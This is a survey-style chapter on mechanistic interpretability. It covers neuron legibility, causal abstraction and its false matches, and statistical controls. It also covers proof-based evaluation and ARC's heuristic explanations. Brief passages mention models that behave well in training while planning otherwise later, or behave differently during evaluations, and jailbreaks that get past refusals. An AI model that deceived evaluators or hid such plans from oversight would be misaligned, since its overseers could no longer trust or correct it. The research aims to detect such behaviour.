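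In 2026 researchers still use the method, but expect less from it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026) gives it a long chapter that covers practical advice and several failures, including instability between runs. Anthropic has moved toward transcoders, which use a similar sparse list but learn to imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. All these methods assume that people can't read the neurons directly, which a well-known researcher disputed in October 2026.

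### The dispute over legible neurons

Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. In 2020, he and several colleagues published *Zoom In*, which presented part of InceptionV1 as an example of superposition. He withdrew that claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) dates to 15 October 2026. He argues that the field misread its main examples and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

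Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have mixed such concepts the most.

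This counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. But a legible new version doesn't prove the original was legible, and Cammarata agrees that the original architecture produces messy deep layers. He says that even in those layers, the worst neurons he followed had grown into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

*Zoom In* had shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also argues that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarises in *Media Monitor* (2026).

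The V shape would make the neuron's behaviour much less arbitrary, but explanations like this are easy to invent after the fact. Cat faces and car fronts are also both symmetrical, and both have a pair of shiny round things near the top, so either feature could replace the V in the explanation. By Deutsch's standard, the explanation is too easy to vary until someone tests it. If it is right, V shapes without cats or cars should activate the neuron, and covering the V in pictures of cats should stop it from activating.

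Cammarata calls the general pattern "recursive generalization". A neuron first detects one thing, then related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts, so what a neuron detects after training is weak evidence that it developed this way. Watching the associations appear in order during training, as Cammarata did, provides better evidence.

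Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed in between, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one calls a single job. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines.

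Reactions ranged from very enthusiastic to dismissive. Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

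Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they concern different things. A neuron's label describes when it is active, but not how thousands of active neurons together produce an answer. Similarly, someone could know what 90% of the words in a legal contract mean without understanding what it commits the parties to.

Goodfire published fuller measurements on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these, another model could tell text that activates a neuron from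 random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The second result is more impressive, because random text is easy to rule out. A description that mentions only "American places" would separate text about Colorado from most random passages, even if the neuron ignored every other state. In a stricter test, a model used a neuron's description to predict its activation on each token. When these predictions replaced the real values, the language model recovered 73% of the performance it could have regained after losing the neuron. The test covered only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find neurons easiest to interpret. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

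Bushnaq had warned in 2024 that even a small rise in loss can undo a great deal of training when a model's loss is already low. The result also came from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose.

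| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Part of this increase may come from the method. Larger models usually start from a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of that loss is smaller in absolute terms and therefore stricter. The post's title also overstates its evidence, since inneratom-ai counted neurons without checking whether people can understand them. Separately, expert neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. This finding bears more directly on Goodfire's choice of model, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model, where the sorting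 depends much less on the token itself.

Shone and Dunlap took a different approach to neurons that look tangled but aren't, examining what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based only on when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. That figure would not include a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts in different contexts.

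In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful. Neurons they selected without training detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So the neurons carry usable meaning, as Cammarata says, and a researcher can find it without a sparse autoencoder. But if the largest Gemma 3 model needs some 286,000 neurons to predict one token, even labelling them all correctly would leave a reader with a very long list and no explanation of how the neurons combine.

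## Explanation as a causal match between network and algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. Researchers in the field often want something shorter and more useful than a list of neuron labels, so they look for a simple algorithm whose steps correspond to events inside the network. Changing a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Such an algorithm would count as an explanation on Woodward's account, because people could use it to answer what-if questions about the network.

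### Four conditions and a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions on its explanations:

- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the network itself, not the product around it, which may add search tools or combine several networks.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network.
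- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces, step by step and without gaps, how the input leads to the output.
- **Falsifiable:** some experiment could show it to be wrong.

Their everyday examples clarify the middle two. Saying that the aether pushed a pen off a desk gives a cause, but the aether doesn't exist. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to something real, but gives no steps. "All metals expand when heated" explains a hot metal rod's expansion by citing a law, while a mechanistic explanation describes how the rod's atoms vibrate more and move further apart.

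Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a network that generalises to new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", in the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, so a faithful explanation must get the intermediate values right at each layer as well as the outputs. Correct outputs alone don't show a match, because two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, and a description of the wrong method would still predict every sorted list.

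Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to argue that a network contains something for an explanation to match. Hilary Putnam and others held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue similarly that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing real. This establishes little about what a network has learned. The orbit network that fitted ellipses forecast better than the one that represented forces, so nobody could have told from its success which of the two descriptions it had learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm the role of those activations, they argue, it would be a miracle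 if the explanation were badly wrong. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

Whether people could understand it is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they could, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak version, they can understand most of the important behaviour. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make understandable to a person.

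Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either version and don't specify exactly which systems the conjecture covers. This makes the conjecture very hard to refute. Krenn and his colleagues could not understand their AI-designed detectors after half a year, but a defender could reply that they needed more time. The conjecture therefore doesn't yet meet the standard of falsifiability that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for explanations, and they call on others to make it precise. They are right that the field depends on the weak version, because nobody could explain networks to people if most of what drives those networks were beyond human understanding.

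### Swapping one value for another

The theory of causal abstraction gives "matching" an exact meaning. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to answer an old question in philosophy, which is what makes a physical system run a particular program. Early accounts asked only for some mapping from the system's states to the program's states. Critics objected that with a free enough choice of mapping, even a rock would count as running any program. Geiger and colleagues require that the mapping also preserve the effects of interventions:

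τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this requirement alone doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, called constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons.

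Researchers usually test for a match with interchange interventions, which replace a value inside the network with the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Algorithm P computes x + y and then adds z, and algorithm Q computes y + z and then adds x. Both always give the same output, so researchers can't tell from ordinary runs which one the network uses.

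Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, and outputs their sum. A researcher who doesn't know this suspects that h₁ holds the intermediate result. She runs the network on the source input (4, 5, 7) and records h₁, which is 9. She then runs it on the base input (1, 2, 3), where h₁ would normally be 3 and the output 6, but overwrites h₁ with 9. The network now outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

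She then makes the same swap in each algorithm. In P, the intermediate result from the source is 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. In Q, it is 5 + 7 = 12, so the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. The network's output matches P's. She can repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs on which the network's output matches an algorithm's is that algorithm's interchange-intervention accuracy.

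In a larger network, the value of x + y may be spread over many neurons. To find it, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap part of the new list, convert it back into activations and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. This method, distributed alignment search, can find variables that no single neuron holds, but researchers who use it fit part of the explanation to the result they are testing for.

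### Two ways to add on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an unusually complete explanation of a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2, and the transformer learned to add on a clock with 113 hours.

The network placed each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets the spacing between numbers. It combined two numbers using the identity

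cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. It did this for several values of w at once, so that a wrong answer with a high score on one circle would have a low score on another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as an example of an explanation that may be faithful in their sense.

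Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers, whereas the Clock multiplies coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can read the sum from that line. When the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, but the sums are 6 and 8. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza therefore gives weak scores for such pairs on any one circle.

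Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which of the two algorithms it learned, and some networks used both in parallel. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that does the same task equally well. Looking for causal matches still makes sense, because Zhong and colleagues could tell the two algorithms apart by studying the networks' internal workings.

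### Maps that match anything

A more serious problem is that the definition of a match doesn't limit how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if any invertible map is allowed. The two most important assumptions are that each layer's activations identify the input, and that for every possible output, some setting of those activations produces it. The first means that a map can recover the whole input from the activations and compute any variable in the algorithm. The second means that after a swap, there are always activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables, such a match doesn't show that the network computes them.

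The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, and it doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on real networks, including untrained ones with random weights. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items were equal in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. On the untrained version of this network, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy.

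The results for language models were more extreme. A sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm first checks whether the two names come in the same order both times and then picks the answer. The maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map for it was almost perfect throughout training.

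An untrained model can't be running an algorithm for choosing names, so these matches must come from the maps. Another experiment supports this, since accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. If the map had matched a general mechanism for choosing names, it should have worked for new names too.

Researchers who allow any map can find variables that aren't there, so the obvious response is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, which are as simple as linear probes, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability to do the task. This makes linear maps look much more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that impression. The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly, and growing evidence suggests they don't always. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss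 a real variable.

### When a linear map misleads

Even linear maps can produce false matches. Suppose we change the neurons in the adding network to h₁ = x + y + z and h₂ = x + y − z, and make the output h₁. The network then adds all three numbers in one step, and nothing uses h₂. But a linear map can still recover x + y as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and z as (h₁ − h₂)/2.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 0. For the source input (4, 5, 7), they are 16 and 2. The map takes x + y = 9 from the source, keeps z = 3 from the base, and converts these back into h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6. The output is 12, as algorithm P predicts, and the output matches P's prediction for every other pair of inputs too. P gets a perfect score even though the network never computes x + y as a separate step. The match would be impossible without h₂, even though deleting h₂ would change none of the network's ordinary outputs.

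*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in language. A model that has learned English grammar makes the verb agree with the subject in number, as in "the keys are". Suppose it also has a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

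They call such a false variable a parasite feature, and they found examples in trained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Parasite features are harder to recognise in real models than the examples suggest, because the directions involved are not as clearly idle as h₂ and, as the researchers acknowledge, it is hard to define when two directions operate independently.

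Whether they matter depends on what the explanation is for. Replying to an earlier criticism of this kind, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that using directions that normally don't affect the network's output doesn't necessarily make an intervention flawed. A parasite feature may work for an engineer who only wants to change the model's answers, but it will mislead one who wants to know how the model produces them without intervention.

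### Thousands of explanations for one network

Flexible maps are only one source of the trouble. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

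They first looked for circuits, the parts of the network that carry out the computation, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 possible interpretations, for a total of 45,543. Finally, they used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

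Algorithms for XOR can differ in the intermediate values they compute. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and returns true if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and returns true if either is true. These would be different explanations of what the network computes between its inputs and its output.

The total of 45,543 overstates the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. They also count a circuit separately from any larger circuit that contains it. And because XOR has only four possible inputs, there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, although the number showed no clear decline beyond four operations.

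As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were tiny and performed a simple task, so this is weak evidence about language models. But the results undermine the second "no miracles" argument. An explanation that passes the standard tests may still be wrong, because explanations that contradict it also pass.

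### Controls and uncertainty

The dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues gives a simple example of how two explanations can tie. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The table compares the network with three explanations of it:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
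| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the simplest doesn't identify the correct one, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both are wrong. The last two columns show interchange interventions, which rule out both. In a large network, however, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

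The paper therefore treats explaining a network as statistical inference, in which researchers estimate an explanation from limited data. They should specify which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they are considering, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set and D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the data can in principle identify it. If several tie, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find. They should also report how much the result changes with different data, random seeds and choices of method.

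The paper gives a statistical test for comparing the trained network with random ones. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If none of 20 random networks does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, comparing it with 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review is positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the probes' accuracy is not evidence of it, because a probe can pick up a word like "awful" even after random layers have processed it. For parts of speech, the trained model beat the random ones only in its middle layers.

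Another test used probes that read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations. The model's initial word representations gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained model's final layers did reliably better than random ones. Training had therefore taught those layers something about geography, but much less than the probe's raw score suggests.

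This control is easy to run, and it would have immediately revealed the perfect matches on untrained Pythia models. But we can't use it to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network much better than a random one. The paper calls eliminating false positives like the Pythia matches a low bar.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Some of the trouble comes from how researchers word their conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest level covers correlations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

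Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, though some prompts, called jailbreaks, get around this.

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from one layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer produces refusals |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it works on new jailbreaks |
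| Changing the activations on one jailbreak makes the model refuse | The change would have prevented that harmful answer | The same change works on other prompts |

By this standard, a label for a sparse autoencoder feature is usually a claim about correlation, because it is based on the inputs that activate the feature. Interchange interventions support the stronger claim that particular swaps of activations have the effects an algorithm predicts. To conclude that the network uses that algorithm, researchers also have to rule out the alternatives, which Méloux and colleagues could not do even for XOR.

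Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the highest level largely impossible to verify without specially controlled data. This is too pessimistic for claims about particular activations, because anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with those activations changed. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented that request as more harmful, researchers must know which change to the activations alters only the represented harmfulness.

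According to its abstract in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also calls for findings to hold when the data change. This would catch maps like the one that failed on new names. But analysis can't separate two concepts that never vary independently in the data. If every positive review is about a restaurant and every negative one is about a film, a researcher can't tell whether a feature represents sentiment or topic until she finds a positive review of a film.

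## Explanation judged by length, proof and use

Thousands of explanations can pass causal tests, even for a network that computes XOR, so researchers need other grounds for preferring one. Some look for the qualities of a good scientific theory, some for a shorter proof about the network, and some for practical results.

### Virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that four schools of philosophy have valued in a theory, and define most of them with formulas. They hold that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true. These are the main ones:

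| Origin | Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | Accuracy | The observed data are probable if the explanation is true |
| | Precision | The explanation allows only a narrow range of data |
| | Co-explanation | The data are more probable together than one by one |
| Thomas Kuhn | Consistency | The explanation contains no contradiction |
| | Simplicity | The explanation is short or assumes few things |
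| | Fruitfulness | The explanation also fits data collected later |
| David Deutsch | Hard to vary | Small edits make the explanation worse |
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Lawfulness | The explanation appeals to general laws |

Co-explanation, the least familiar of these measures, is how much more likely observations are to occur together under an explanation than if they were independent. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model uses a single component to continue repeated patterns in both English and computer code, but that the component has only a 50% chance of working. The model then has a 0.5 probability of succeeding in each, and also a 0.5 probability of succeeding in both, because the component works for both or for neither. If the model instead used two unrelated components, each with a 50% chance of working, the probability of both successes would be 0.25 and the co-explanation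 would be zero. With the single component, the co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

Simplicity is harder to measure, because different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how few features are active at once. By that count, a dictionary of a million features that describes an activation with one feature is simpler than a dictionary of a thousand features that needs two. But the two descriptions are about equally long, because picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, and so does picking two out of a thousand. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed description length as a measure for autoencoders in 2024. *Evaluating Explanations* credits it with stopping the needless splitting of features in large dictionaries.

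For Deutsch's criterion, the framework uses this score:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the accuracy of explanation E and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. This definition makes the criterion exact, but a poor explanation can pass if every improvement needs several edits at once. The result also depends on the measure of complexity. One suggested measure, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, cannot be computed in general.

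Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods against the virtues. Grouping similar inputs and describing a typical member of each group gives testable predictions but no mechanism. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy, but their explanations may be easy to vary, because some features barely affect the output and researchers can adjust them freely. Circuit explanations are causal and testable.

Researchers also check that a circuit is complete by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network and comparing the results. Suppose two components can each produce "Paris" and the proposed circuit contains only one. The circuit works, but if we remove that component from both, the circuit fails while the network still answers "Paris", which shows that the circuit is missing a backup. However, researchers usually explain each task separately, with no general principle about which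 circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved.

Compact proofs get the highest ratings under the framework. Jaburi, one of the raters, contributed to that line of work. The ratings come from a rubric with three grades, not from the framework's formulas, which can't yet be applied to most explanations of networks because those are labels or diagrams that don't assign probabilities to anything. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to settle a dispute.

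### Proofs that an explanation makes shorter

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation of a network by how much it helps to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a lot of computation. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes almost no computation, but the bound is uninformative. A good explanation allows a proof that needs little computation and still gives a high lower bound.

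Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

Their explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. For the input 51, 51, 51, 52, the number 52 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, more than the three 51s combined.

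The first structured proof relies on how distracting numbers mix. Take the input 10, 30, 52, 20. The proof treats the last number separately because the network produces its answer at that position. If the network is right when the first two numbers are both 10, and when they are both 30, then it is right with one of each, because the mixture is no worse than the worse of the two. The researchers therefore only have to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are on the order of 64³ of these, or 262,144. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on size to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

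| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof without rearrangement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

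The rearrangement shows how understanding improves a guarantee. Suppose one part of a score is 0 for small numbers and 10 for large ones, and another part is 10 for small numbers and 0 for large ones. The total is always 10. Someone who adds the worst case of each part can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. If she knows how the second part depends on the number, she can add that dependence to the first part before taking the worst case, and guarantee 10.

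Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The relation was loose, with closeness of fit accounting for 41% of the variation even in the type of proof with the clearest trend.

The method has not scaled to large models, mainly because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. Even in a one-layer network, when the researchers approximated three matrices separately instead of approximating their product, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. In 2025 *Evaluating Explanations* still listed useful guarantees for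 much larger models as an open problem.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. Such a statement is easy to write for "output the largest number" and very hard to write for "answer honestly". If two incompatible explanations allow equally short proofs of the same bound, proof length can't distinguish between them.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a way around worst cases in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They start from a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. Someone can prove this by trying all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, but they call that proof a valid but bad explanation, because each step seems to work out by coincidence and the proof is therefore as surprising as the fact it was meant to explain.

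Their alternative, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since developed, is a heuristic explanation. It treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection, and gives an estimate that later arguments can revise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a report is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials, while measuring each condition separately takes about three million. But if the second condition always holds when the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹², so its accuracy depends on how well someone has searched for such connections.

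ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates but has not formally defined the term. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate may never rest on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until there was an argument covering the other inputs. This rule is meant for networks that behave well in tests for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

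ARC judges success by its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, with which a mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling in the same time. With time for 10,000 runs, for example, the estimator's squared error should be at most the variance of the output divided by 10,000. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the estimator is tested on many randomly chosen questions about the network. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

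ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as long and as opaque as the network. An algorithm would read them. This standard differs greatly from the others because an explanation could succeed completely without helping anyone understand the network.

Arguments can also mislead an estimator without containing false statements. If someone points out only the connections that make a catastrophe less likely, the estimate will be too low. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for every computation it presents. The penalty favours short arguments over exhaustive calculation and so helps in finding good ones, but someone could still select arguments to mislead.

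ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates averages, variances and higher-order statistics layer by layer. For wide networks, this method beats sampling both in theory and in experiments, including on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units.

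Trained networks are the harder case, because training puts structure into the weights and the estimator needs information about that structure. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC's plan to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold. Winer notes that someone could in principle scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal anything beyond its outputs. ARC therefore hopes to record the structure as it forms during training.

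*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises another difficulty. If a model behaves well in training while planning to behave differently later, an explanation of why it performs well could leave out the plan, because the plan contributes nothing to performance. ARC needs explanations that cover such plans without covering every other detail irrelevant to performance.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding explanations of networks is about as tractable as training them. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

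### Usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that they were disappointed by progress in reverse-engineering networks and now measure their work by proxy tasks. A proxy task is a test on today's models that stands in for a larger goal, such as keeping future models from behaving differently during evaluations. They recommend trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

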